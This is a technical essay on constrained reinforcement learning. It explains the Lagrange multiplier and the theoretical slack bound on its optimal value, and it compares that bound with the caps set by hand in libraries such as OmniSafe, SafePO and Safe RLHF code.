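# Caps on the Lagrange multiplier in deep safe reinforcement learning and the theoretical bound they stand in for

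## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for unwanted events, such as a robot driving into a hazard zone, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The Lagrangian method, a widely used way to train such an agent, multiplies the cost by a weight called the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. The training procedure raises λ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under.

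OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lets users cap the multiplier λ with a setting called `lagrangian_upper_bound`. Its documentation page, *Lagrange Multiplier*, describes the setting as the upper bound of the multiplier and gives the default as None, but offers no advice on choosing a value. OmniSafe's tutorial, *Lagrangian Methods*, omits the setting from its list of options. In the source code, a single line keeps λ between zero and the bound after every update. The comment on that line, "enforce: lambda in [0, inf]", is accurate only when no bound is set. Users who want a cap therefore have to choose the number themselves, and one that is too low can leave the agent permanently over its cost limit, because the weight on cost cannot rise far enough. Convergence proofs also keep λ in a bounded interval, but with an upper end calculated from how far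 a safe policy stays under the limit. Whether the caps in code correspond to that bound depends first on what λ measures.

### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, its return, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

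maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A CMDP may have several costs with a limit for each, but one is enough here. Theoretical work usually discounts later steps, while the benchmarks mostly use plain sums over an episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) uses such sums in Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks it introduced. Episodes last 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the limit d is 25, so a robot may average 25 unsafe steps per episode. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy with no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in each of the others meets it exactly.

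In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has three routes across a warehouse floor with hazards. It can also pick a route at random at the start of each episode.

| Route | Return | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour around the hazards | 10 | 5 |
| Skirt the edge of the hazards | 50 | 15 |
| Straight through | 150 | 65 |

With d = 25, always taking the straight route violates the constraint. The robot's best policy is to skirt the hazards in 80% of episodes and go straight through in the other 20%, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and a return of 70.

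### The Lagrangian and its dual function

The Lagrangian replaces the hard limit with a price:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, reward minus λ times cost, plus a constant λd that does not affect which policy is best. The dual function is the highest value that any policy can reach at that λ:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

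For a policy that respects the limit, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the return. Therefore g(λ) is never below the best safe return, whatever λ is. The optimal multiplier λ* minimizes g. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning, meaning that the minimum of g equals the best safe return. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly under the limit, which is called the Slater condition.

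For the robot, g(λ) is the largest of three lines: 10 + 20λ for the detour, 50 + 10λ for skirting and 150 − 40λ for the straight route. At λ = 0, cost has no weight, so the straight route gives the largest value and g is 150. As λ grows, g falls to 70 at λ = 2, where the lines for skirting and the straight route cross, and then rises. So λ* = 2, and the minimum of 70 equals the return of the best safe mixture.

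At λ = 2, skirting and going straight score the same, so knowing λ* does not determine how the robot should split its episodes between the two. An algorithm that adjusts λ tends to hover around such a point, switching between the two routes.

### What the optimal multiplier measures

Let P(d) be the best return achievable under limit d. Suppose someone changes the limit to d′, and let π′ be the best policy under the new limit. At λ* no policy can push the Lagrangian above P(d), so J_R(π′) − λ*(J_C(π′) − d) ≤ P(d). Since J_C(π′) is at most d′, this gives

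P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

A straight line with slope λ* through the point (d, P(d)) thus lies on or above the whole curve of best achievable return. Where the curve is smooth, the line is its tangent, and λ* is the rate at which the best return rises with the cost limit. The robot's curve has slope 2 at d = 25, so a limit of 26 would allow a return of 72. Between costs of 5 and 15 the slope is 4, so a limit of 10 would double λ*. At a corner of the curve, such as d = 15, any value between the slopes on either side is a valid λ*. Applied to costs below d, the same inequality gives an upper bound on λ* if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

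The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Its units are return per unit of cost, so its value depends on how the designer scores the task. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by the same constant. If the warehouse scored deliveries on a scale ten times larger, λ* would be 20 and the robot should behave as before.

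The return given up for each unit of cost reduction also differs between tasks and between limits within a task. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated tasks at 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the resulting return and cost. On one navigation task the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while on another the slope barely changed. Even after they rescaled the reward and cost gradients to comparable size, the value of λ at which cost met a given limit varied from task to task. This variation is a first reason to doubt that a single constant could cap λ on every task.

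### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Computing g(λ) is infeasible when training a neural network, because it requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every λ. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines used by Ray and colleagues, instead alternates small updates to the policy and the multiplier. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO clips the ratio between the action's new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), this removes the incentive to push the ratio any further in one update.

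Each iteration starts by running the current policy for a batch of episodes (20,000 steps in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues) and averaging their total costs to estimate J_C. One critic network predicts future reward from each state, and another predicts future cost. The program uses these predictions to compute two advantages for every action in the batch: A_R, how much more reward the action brought than the policy's average in that state, and A_C, how much more cost. Separate critics matter because λ can change quickly, as Stooke and colleagues note, and a single critic trained to predict reward minus λ times cost would be out of date after each change.

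The policy update then runs ordinary PPO on the combined advantage A_R − λA_C. An action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1 has a combined advantage of 1 at λ = 2, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 4 the combined advantage is −1, so PPO makes the action less likely. The OmniSafe code also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, a rescaling that Stooke and colleagues used to keep the size of policy steps steady as λ grows.

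The dual update moves the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The rule is gradient descent on the dual function, whose slope at λ is d minus the cost of the policy that is best at that λ. Convergence proofs rely on λ moving more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is always close to the best response to the current price. OmniSafe's tutorial places this step after the policy update, while the code performs it first. The effect is only that the policy update uses a λ one iteration fresher.

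Suppose η = 0.01 and the robot could immediately find its best route for any λ. It starts at λ = 0 and takes the straight route, which exceeds the cost limit by 40, so λ rises by 0.4 per iteration. Once λ passes 2, the robot skirts the hazards. Its cost drops to 15, which is 10 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 per iteration until the straight route is best again. Each increase in λ offsets four decreases, so over many iterations the robot goes straight one time in five, which is the optimal mixture. But no single iteration has the right policy, and stopping training at an arbitrary moment gives a robot with a cost of either 65 or 15.

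Implementations also depart from the plain rule. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a second library, SafePO, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, an initial λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. The plain rule would raise λ to 0.876 in one step. SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by the size of recent gradients, so the first step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. λ therefore rises to about 0.036, and if the cost stays at 50, λ takes nearly 60 updates to reach 2.

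The method still works tolerably well. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost and kept about 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which has more theoretical support, left 59% of the excess cost. These figures are averages over three random seeds with hand-tuned settings. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) describes it as an open question whether PPO-Lagrangian satisfies any worst-case guarantee on the constraint.

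### Constraint and penalty

The combined advantage has the same form whether λ adapts or stays fixed, but a constraint lets the designer set the cost limit (here 25) and leaves training to find the weight. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses the weight instead, and the resulting cost may be above or below the intended limit. In the warehouse example, fixing λ at 1 gives the straight route a score of 85 and skirting a score of 35, so the robot keeps going straight through at a cost of 65. At λ = 3 it skirts, leaving 10 units of permitted cost unused.

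Ray and colleagues give two arguments for using a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight before training, so the designer finds out only afterwards whether the penalty was too weak or so severe that the agent learned nothing. Second, a fixed weight does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

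*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) also argues for constraints, but it acknowledges some advantages of penalties. A fixed penalty leaves the usual training pipeline unchanged and often gives a serviceable baseline, and some preferences have no natural threshold to use as a limit. In deep learning, a constrained solver must also estimate the constraints from small batches of data on a non-convex problem, where it loses its global guarantees and may oscillate or diverge. The paper still holds that convenience alone doesn't justify softening a non-negotiable requirement. That seems right for a cost limit that is meant to be enforced, and it matters for caps on the multiplier. If the multiplier stays at its cap while cost is still over the limit, it has stopped adapting, and the agent is training under a fixed penalty whose value nobody chose for that purpose.

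### Why implementers limit the multiplier

Implementers cap λ for practical reasons. The dual update accumulates past violations, so λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving, and it overshoots. Stooke and colleagues saw cost oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. A large λ also multiplies the cost gradient and its noise, which can destabilise learning by changing the policy's parameters too much in one step. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes very large multipliers to constraints whose required behaviour takes the agent a long time to discover, since λ climbs throughout the search. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), which applies a multiplier to a different kind of constraint, reports that the multiplier's gradient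 tends to explode in practice, and smooths it with a median over the last eight values. Swings in the multiplier can also reduce return. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate to 0.1 on a task with a four-legged robot, the oscillations in cost went away, but the weight on cost swung between its extremes and the robot earned less in the long run. Some implementers clamp λ. Others normalise it, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does, which keeps the update bounded but still lets one constraint dominate it when necessary.

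## How slack bounds the optimal multiplier

If some policy still earns a decent return at a cost well under d, the inequality P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d) implies that λ* cannot be very large. Convergence proofs use this observation to derive a numerical bound on λ*, which they then use to set an upper limit on λ.

### The Slater condition and the slack bound

The slack of a policy is the amount by which its expected cost is below the limit, ξ = d − J_C(π). The Slater condition requires at least one policy, π_safe, to have ξ > 0. This policy does not need a high reward, and on many tasks one that keeps the robot still would qualify.

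Let π* be the best policy that respects the limit. Strong duality, the zero duality gap of the previous section, gives the starting point:

J_R(π*) = g(λ*).

Since g(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the value for π_safe:

g(λ*) ≥ J_R(π_safe) − λ*(J_C(π_safe) − d).

The bracket equals −ξ, which turns the right-hand side into J_R(π_safe) + λ*ξ. Therefore

J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π_safe) + λ*ξ,

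and, because ξ is positive, dividing by it gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_safe)) / ξ.

The numerator of this slack bound is the return that π_safe gives up, and the denominator is how far its cost falls below the limit, so the quotient is the average return given up per unit of cost reduction. λ* is the return given up for the first unit below the limit. Later units require giving up at least as much because the curve of best returns is concave, and π_safe may also lie below that curve, so the average is at least λ*. For the warehouse robot, the detour gives a bound of (70 − 10)/(25 − 5) = 3, and skirting gives (70 − 50)/(25 − 15) = 2, which equals λ*.

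Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, prove a slightly more general version. For any number C, every λ with g(λ) ≤ C satisfies λ ≤ (C − J_R(π_safe))/ξ, by the same steps with C in place of J_R(π*). The reason is easy to picture: the line J_R(π_safe) + λξ lies on or under g everywhere and climbs at rate ξ, so g cannot stay low far from zero. Setting C to the best safe return gives the slack bound for every minimiser of g, if there are several. (Anyone checking the paper should know that its constraint is a utility of at least b, which flips the signs, and that its γ is the slack, not the discount factor.)

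### A three-action example

The warehouse numbers are awkward to use here, so this section uses a smaller problem with one decision and three actions. The agent may also choose among the actions at random.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 2 |
| Fast | 10 | 6 |

With d = 3, the best policy takes the moderate action 75% of the time and the fast action 25% of the time, for a cost of 3 and a return of 7. The dual function is the maximum of three lines: 3λ for the safe action, 6 + λ for the moderate one and 10 − 3λ for the fast one. It is lowest where the moderate and fast lines cross, at λ = 1 and a value of 7, so λ* = 1.

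The safe action has slack 3 and gives up all 7 units of return, so its slack bound is 7/3. The moderate action has slack 1 and gives up 1 unit, so its bound is 1, equal to λ*. The moderate action gives the tighter bound because it maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 1, which makes the only inequality in the derivation an equality. The safe action's Lagrangian value there is only 3, so its bound is looser.

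With a tighter limit of d = 1, the best policy splits evenly between the safe and moderate actions, for a return of 3. Each unit of cost adds 3 units of return, so λ* = 3. The moderate action exceeds the limit, so it gives no bound. The safe action gives a bound of 3/1 = 3, which again equals λ*.

| Cost limit d | Best return | λ* | Slack bound, safe action | Slack bound, moderate action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
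| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | any value from 1 to 3 | 3 | no slack |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | over the limit |
| 0 | 0 | any value from 3 up | no slack | over the limit |

The last row shows why the Slater condition matters. At d = 0 the safe action meets the limit exactly and no policy stays strictly under it, so the condition fails. The dual function then falls to 0 at λ = 3 and remains there, so every larger λ is also optimal. The problem still has a solution, but its optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

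### A cruder bound from the range of rewards

The slack bound contains J_R(π*), which nobody knows before training. Theorists usually replace the numerator with the largest difference in return that the reward scale allows. If every reward lies in [0,1] and γ is the discount factor, a discounted return lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the range that Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, use for their value functions. No policy can give up more than that, so

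λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ξ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 100/ξ. For undiscounted episodes of H steps, the same argument gives H/ξ.

The crude bound doesn't require J_R(π*), but it is looser. In the three-action example, returns range over 10 units, so the safe action's crude bound is 10/3 at d = 3, not far above the tighter bound of 7/3. At d = 0.1, the crude bound is 100, while λ* and the slack bound are both 3. The slack bound stays at 3 because the return given up shrinks along with the slack, whereas the crude bound's numerator remains 10.

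The formula for the bound also depends on how returns are scaled. Hong and Tewari multiply the return by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. If a paper does this to both reward and cost, its crude bound is 1/ξ. This is the same number as before, because the slack shrinks by the same factor. Someone who copied 1/ξ from such a paper but measured slack on ordinary discounted costs would get a bound 100 times too small at γ = 0.99.

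The derivation of the slack bound does not require J_R to be a sum of rewards. In language-model alignment, a common objective is the expected score from a reward model minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the constraint may be a limit on an expected harm score. If F is the whole objective, including the penalty, the same steps give λ* ≤ (F(π*) − F(π_safe))/ξ. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, state the bound for any concave objective and constraint, which covers this case if a whole response counts as one action. When the reference model has slack, it can serve as π_safe. Its drift penalty is zero, so the numerator is the improvement that alignment brings. When the reference model is over the limit, the designer needs another safe policy. A model that refuses every request would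 have slack, but it may drift so far from the reference that the bound becomes very loose.

### Why proofs use a wider interval

The algorithms analyzed in primal-dual proofs project λ onto an interval [0, B] after each dual update, so a value above B becomes B. OmniSafe's clamp does the same. Setting B to the slack bound would guarantee that λ* is in the interval, but proofs commonly set B to twice that bound because of how they use the multiplier to bound the constraint violation.

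The argument is short if the algorithm can measure costs exactly. Let π_k be the policy at iteration k, let c_k = J_C(π_k) − d be its excess cost, and let λ start at zero. Compare λ_k with any fixed λ in [0, B]. Projection onto an interval never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

(λ_{k+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_k − λ)² + 2ηc_k(λ_k − λ) + η²c_k².

Summing over K iterations and rearranging gives

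Σ c_k(λ − λ_k) ≤ λ²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ c_k².

Suppose also that each π_k comes within ε_k of the highest possible Lagrangian at λ_k. Since π* respects the limit, its Lagrangian is at least J_R(π*), and therefore

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k) + λ_k c_k ≤ ε_k.

Adding this up over k and combining it with the previous sum cancels the terms in λ_k:

Σ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k)) + λ Σ c_k ≤ Σ ε_k + λ²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ c_k².

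Now divide by K, and let π be the policy that picks one of the K policies at random for each episode. The fixed λ is still free. Choosing λ = B if π is over the limit, and λ = 0 otherwise, gives

J_R(π*) − J_R(π) + B[J_C(π) − d]₊ ≤ δ,

where [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and δ collects the error terms. Ding and colleagues make the same choice between the two ends of the interval. With a step size of η = 1/√K, the terms from the dual update shrink like 1/√K.

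The weight on the violation in the proof is therefore B, because the comparison value λ must lie inside the interval and so can be no larger than B.

### The violation lemma

A small δ does not by itself guarantee a small violation, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more reward than π*. J_R(π*) − J_R(π) is then negative and can offset the penalty. The lemma bounds the size of this offset.

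**Lemma.** If strong duality holds, B > λ*, and J_R(π*) − J_R(π) + B[J_C(π) − d]₊ ≤ δ, then [J_C(π) − d]₊ ≤ δ/(B − λ*).

To prove this, let v = [J_C(π) − d]₊ be the violation. Since J_C(π) ≤ d + v, the return J_R(π) is at most P(d + v), which is at most J_R(π*) + λ*v by the inequality that opened this section. Exceeding the limit by v can therefore raise the return above J_R(π*) by at most λ*v. Substituting this bound into the assumption gives (B − λ*)v ≤ δ, and dividing by B − λ* completes the proof.

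Ding and colleagues use the same argument and state the result for B ≥ 2λ*, where it simplifies to v ≤ 2δ/B. Their printed proof wrongly says that the violating policy earns no more than π*, which is not true in general (the fast action earns 10, while π* earns 7). The rest of their argument holds if P(d + v) replaces J_R(π*) at that step.

In the three-action example at d = 3, suppose training has brought δ down to 0.1. The lemma then guarantees a violation of at most 0.1 with B = 2, and at most 1, a third of the limit, with B = 1.1. With B = 1, equal to λ*, it gives no guarantee, and it shouldn't, because always taking the fast action gives 7 − 10 + 1 × 3 = 0, which satisfies the inequality with δ = 0 even though the cost is 3 over the limit. At this value of B, the extra return exactly offsets the penalty for the extra cost. If B is below λ*, the agent gains by exceeding the limit.

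So a cap has to exceed λ* by a margin, and the slack bound alone doesn't provide one. At d = 3, the moderate action gives a valid bound of 1, but a designer who used it as a cap would still have no guarantee.

Doubling the slack bound always leaves a margin above λ*, as long as the bound is positive. Any factor above one also works. With B = 1.5λ*, for instance, the lemma gives v ≤ 3δ/B. But a larger B also increases δ, because the dual update contributes a term that grows with B². With η = 1/√K, this term adds B²/(2√K(B − λ*)) to the bound on the violation, and that addition is smallest at B = 2λ*. The remaining error terms grow more slowly with B or not at all, and they move the best value somewhat higher. The customary factor of two is therefore a sensible choice for this style of proof if the slack bound is close to λ*.

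### Two published intervals

Ding and colleagues study episodes of H steps with rewards and utilities in [0,1]. They project the multiplier onto [0, 2H/ξ], whose upper end is twice the crude bound H/ξ. With this interval and a dual step size of 1/√K over K episodes, they prove that total lost return and total violation both grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the averages per episode go to zero.

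In Safety Gym, episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have slack above 25. If rewards were scaled into [0,1], the interval would therefore have to extend to at least 2 × 1,000/25 = 80. If the safest known policy had a cost of 15, its slack would be 10 and the interval would extend to 200. These are worst-case figures, and λ* may be far smaller, but that can't be proved from the reward range alone.

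Ying and colleagues treat a network of n agents, each with its own constraint and multiplier, and project each multiplier onto [0, μ̄]. They assume that the problem has a first-order stationary point (a policy and multipliers that satisfy the usual local optimality conditions) with every multiplier below μ̄, but they do not compute μ̄. They describe bounded dual regions as a common assumption in constrained optimisation and justify it by the slack bound when the problem is concave and the Slater condition holds. Outside that case, μ̄ is only assumed to be large enough, much like a cap chosen by hand.

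Each iteration of their algorithm sets the multiplier to a step size times the current violation, divided by n, and clips the result to [0, μ̄], so past violations do not accumulate. The step size grows with the cube root of the planned number of iterations, so in a long run even a modest violation can raise the multiplier to μ̄. Widening the interval also requires a smaller step size for the policy, because the smoothness constant of the Lagrangian grows in proportion to 1 + μ̄. This is the theoretical counterpart of the practical worry that a large λ makes policy updates unstable.

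Ying and colleagues use a convergence measure that is zero when no small allowed change to the policy or the multipliers would improve the Lagrangian for the player making the change. If a constraint fails while its multiplier is below μ̄, the upper end of the interval, the multiplier can still rise, so the measure is not zero. Once the multiplier is at μ̄ it cannot rise, and the measure can be zero even though cost is over the limit. They therefore require the multipliers to lie in the interior before they conclude that the point solves the original conditions. Assuming that one such point exists inside the interval does not ensure that the algorithm ends there.

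### Conditions behind the guarantee

The algorithm of Ding and colleagues takes the slack ξ as an input, so someone must know a safe policy, or at least a positive lower bound on how safe a policy can be. Underestimating ξ widens the interval allowed for the multiplier and slows the guaranteed convergence, while overestimating it narrows the interval, possibly enough to exclude λ*. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, replace the Slater condition with one they call less restrictive and obtain a probabilistic bound on the multiplier.

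Strong duality has to hold for the policies that the agent can represent. If the agent in the three-action example could not randomise, its best safe choice at d = 3 would be the moderate action, with a return of 6. The dual function would not change, because some pure action always maximises the Lagrangian, so its minimum would still be 7 at λ* = 1. The slack bound from the moderate action would be (6 − 6)/1 = 0, which is too low, since λ* = 1. In general, a duality gap of Δ adds Δ/ξ to the slack bound, which is 1 in this example, and changes the lemma's guarantee to (δ + Δ)/(B − λ*).

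Ying and colleagues state the requirement explicitly in their version of the slack bound. The occupancy measures of the policy class, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, must form a convex set once limit points are included. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition, but the set of policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent may not. A flexible network may still come close enough for Δ to be small.

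The guarantee also depends on policy updates that keep the ε terms small. Ding and colleagues note that several earlier methods relied on a solver that returns a near-optimal policy for each multiplier. Their own algorithm instead takes a single step, which mixes the old policy with a little uniform randomness, then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its estimated value, with utility weighted by the multiplier. They prove that the errors of these steps add up slowly enough, but the proof requires transition probabilities that are linear in known features and value estimates with a bonus for rarely tried actions. PPO with neural networks meets neither condition. If its policy updates stall, δ stays large and the lemma permits a large violation however wide the interval is.

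Even when every condition holds, the result concerns an average over training. Ding and colleagues sum the signed excess across episodes before discarding a negative total, so episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. The policy in the lemma is also drawn at random from all K policies. A robot that keeps switching routes, as in the warehouse example, can therefore satisfy the theorem even if its last policy, the one a deep learning run usually saves, is well over the limit.

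## How code limits the multiplier

The proofs derive an upper limit on λ from slack, but none of the implementations described below does. Some use a manually chosen constant, others use a formula that limits λ but was chosen for another purpose, and several set no upper limit.

Implementations often set no upper limit on the multiplier λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard dual update in constrained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a language model on scores learned from people's judgements) as a gradient step followed by projection onto the non-negative numbers. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses an Adam step and the same projection in PPO-Lagrangian, and states that there is no upper bound. Its dual update also adds a score from a vision-language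 model to the excess cost, so λ can rise while measured cost is under the limit. The *EigenSafe* (2025) implementation uses a single positive number as its multiplier, which reportedly grew large enough during training to enforce the safety constraints.

### Clamping after the dual update

OmniSafe's algorithms share a multiplier class that updates λ after each batch. It takes a gradient step on the loss −λ(J_C − d) with the PyTorch optimiser named in the settings, usually Adam, and then clamps λ. The clamp limits λ itself, so a run in which λ never reaches the bound is identical to a run without one.

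Clamping λ does not change the running average of past gradients that Adam keeps. Adam moves λ in the direction of this average, and PyTorch's default settings give the newest gradient a weight of only 0.1. Suppose the warehouse robot has long been driving straight through the hazards, 40 over the limit, with λ at its cap, and then switches to skirting them, 10 under the limit. Plain gradient descent would lower λ at once, but Adam's average keeps pointing upwards for another 15 updates. At 20,000 steps per update, λ stays at the cap for 300,000 steps after the robot has become safe.

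FOCOPS, the algorithm in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, projects its multiplier ν onto the interval [0, ν_max]. The stated purpose of ν_max is to keep ν from becoming too large, and the paper does not derive its value from slack. In the paper's theory, each policy update has its own exact multiplier, which solves a dual problem with ν ≥ 0 and no upper limit. The worst-case bound on the updated policy's cost applies to a policy computed with that multiplier. Solving the dual problem is impractical for large state spaces, so the practical version takes a gradient step instead and adds ν_max. The bound does not cover a policy computed with ν held below its exact value.

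How much the cap is needed depends on the rest of the formula. In the FOCOPS paper, the multiplier ν multiplies the cost advantage directly. At ν = 50 the cost term is 50 times its size at ν = 1, while the term that keeps the new policy near the old one stays the same. OmniSafe's version of FOCOPS, which writes the multiplier as λ, divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so the weight on the cost advantage stays below 1 before the algorithm's fixed scaling. In that code, a cap copied from the paper is no longer needed to prevent oversized steps, but it still limits the weight of cost relative to reward, and that weight enforces the constraint.

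Each iteration of Constrained Update Projection (CUP) first runs PPO on reward alone, then takes a second step that lowers cost while staying close to the policy just obtained. In OmniSafe's code, the second step weights the cost advantage by λ(1 − γκ)/(1 − γ), where κ is a smoothing parameter from advantage estimation. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, the values in SafePO's documentation, the factor after λ is 5.95. The second step has no reward term, so λ sets the weight of cost reduction relative to the penalty for moving away from the first step's policy, and a cap on λ limits that weight. At these values, a cap of 0.2 limits the weight on the cost advantage to about 1.2, and it is not comparable with a cap of 0.2 in PPO-Lagrangian.

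In 2025, the SafePO user GoodEureka reported in *Issues about cup* that SafePO's CUP has an upper bound of 0.2 on λ, that λ reached it very quickly, and that training then seemed to degrade into plain PPO. Under the run's settings, λ starts at 0.001 and rises by about 0.035 per update, so it reaches the cap on the sixth update, after 120,000 of the run's 10 million steps. The configuration file in the report lists the initial value and the learning rate but no cap, so someone comparing runs by their configuration files would miss the cap.

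The cap may not be the only cause. GoodEureka also noted that an early-stopping rule usually ended the second step after one update. On the same task, where the cost limit is 25, OmniSafe's benchmark page *On-Policy Algorithms* lists an average cost of 19 for CUP and 56 for plain PPO. So CUP can satisfy the constraint on this task, although the two libraries may differ in more than the cap. OmniSafe's CUP and FOCOPS classes don't hard-code a cap and instead use whatever their configuration files set.

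*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method for fine-tuning a language model against a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A launch script by PKU-Alignment, which maintains the method's code, starts λ at 1.0, caps it at 5.0 and sets its learning rate to 0.1. No comment explains the cap. The script also turns off the normalisation of rewards and costs, so the suitable size of λ depends on the raw scores of two separately trained models. If a retrained cost model produced scores half as large, with the cost limit still at zero, the optimal multiplier λ* would double but the cap would still be 5.0.

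*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the dual update with a fixed weight λ, applied only to cost above the limit. Its theorem guarantees a violation of at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward. A policy that violates the limit by v incurs a penalty of λv, which exceeds any possible gain in reward if v is larger than R_max/λ. This argument doesn't use slack. For returns of at most 10 and a tolerated violation of 0.1, the formula requires a weight of at least 100. The experiments instead use what the paper calls a fixed moderate λ, and the paper cites ablations as evidence that a reasonable value keeps safety high. So the experiments don't use the theorem's constant, even though the method has no adaptive multiplier to keep stable.

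### A maximum on a PID controller

Stooke and colleagues proposed setting λ with a PID controller to damp the oscillations of the plain dual update. The controller recomputes λ at each update as a weighted sum of the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its recent rate of increase (the proportional, integral and derivative terms). A large excess can therefore raise λ to a maximum in a single update, and λ can fall just as fast if the accumulated total is small.

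If the code limits only the sum, the accumulated term can keep growing after λ reaches its maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the accumulated term has reached 150, λ stays at 100 until that term falls by 50, ignoring the other two terms. With an integral weight of 0.01 and a robot 10 under the constraint limit, the term falls by 0.1 per update, so this takes 500 updates. Limiting the accumulated term as well avoids the delay.

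### Storing the multiplier in another form

A program can also store an unrestricted number u and compute λ from it. The optimiser then updates u, and λ stays positive without projection. The table shows the values of λ that three such formulas give, with a maximum of B = 5 for the scaled sigmoid.

| Stored number u | Softplus, ln(1 + eᵘ) | Exponential, eᵘ | Scaled sigmoid, B/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
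| −3 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 20.1 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 22,026 | 4.9998 |

Softplus does not cap λ. When u is large, λ is almost equal to u, so it can grow as far as u can. The slope of λ with respect to u is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small and close to 1 once λ exceeds about 3. Under plain gradient descent, a softplus multiplier therefore grows slowly from a small initial value and later behaves like a multiplier stored directly. Ray and colleagues' description of PPO-Lagrangian requires only λ ≥ 0 and mentions neither softplus nor a cap.

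The exponential form amounts to storing the logarithm of λ. It has no cap either, and it grows much faster. The gradient of −λ(J_C − d) with respect to u is −λ(J_C − d), so a plain gradient step with learning rate α gives

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

The step is proportional to λ, so increases compound. Suppose λ starts at 1 with α = 0.1, as in the PKU-Alignment script, and the cost stays 1 over the limit. λ is 1.1 after one update, passes 5 on the ninth and 300 on the twelfth, and reaches about 10¹⁷ on the thirteenth. A program that updates λ this way needs a maximum to keep the arithmetic finite, whatever the value of λ*. Here, capping λ at 5 means clamping u at ln 5, or about 1.61.

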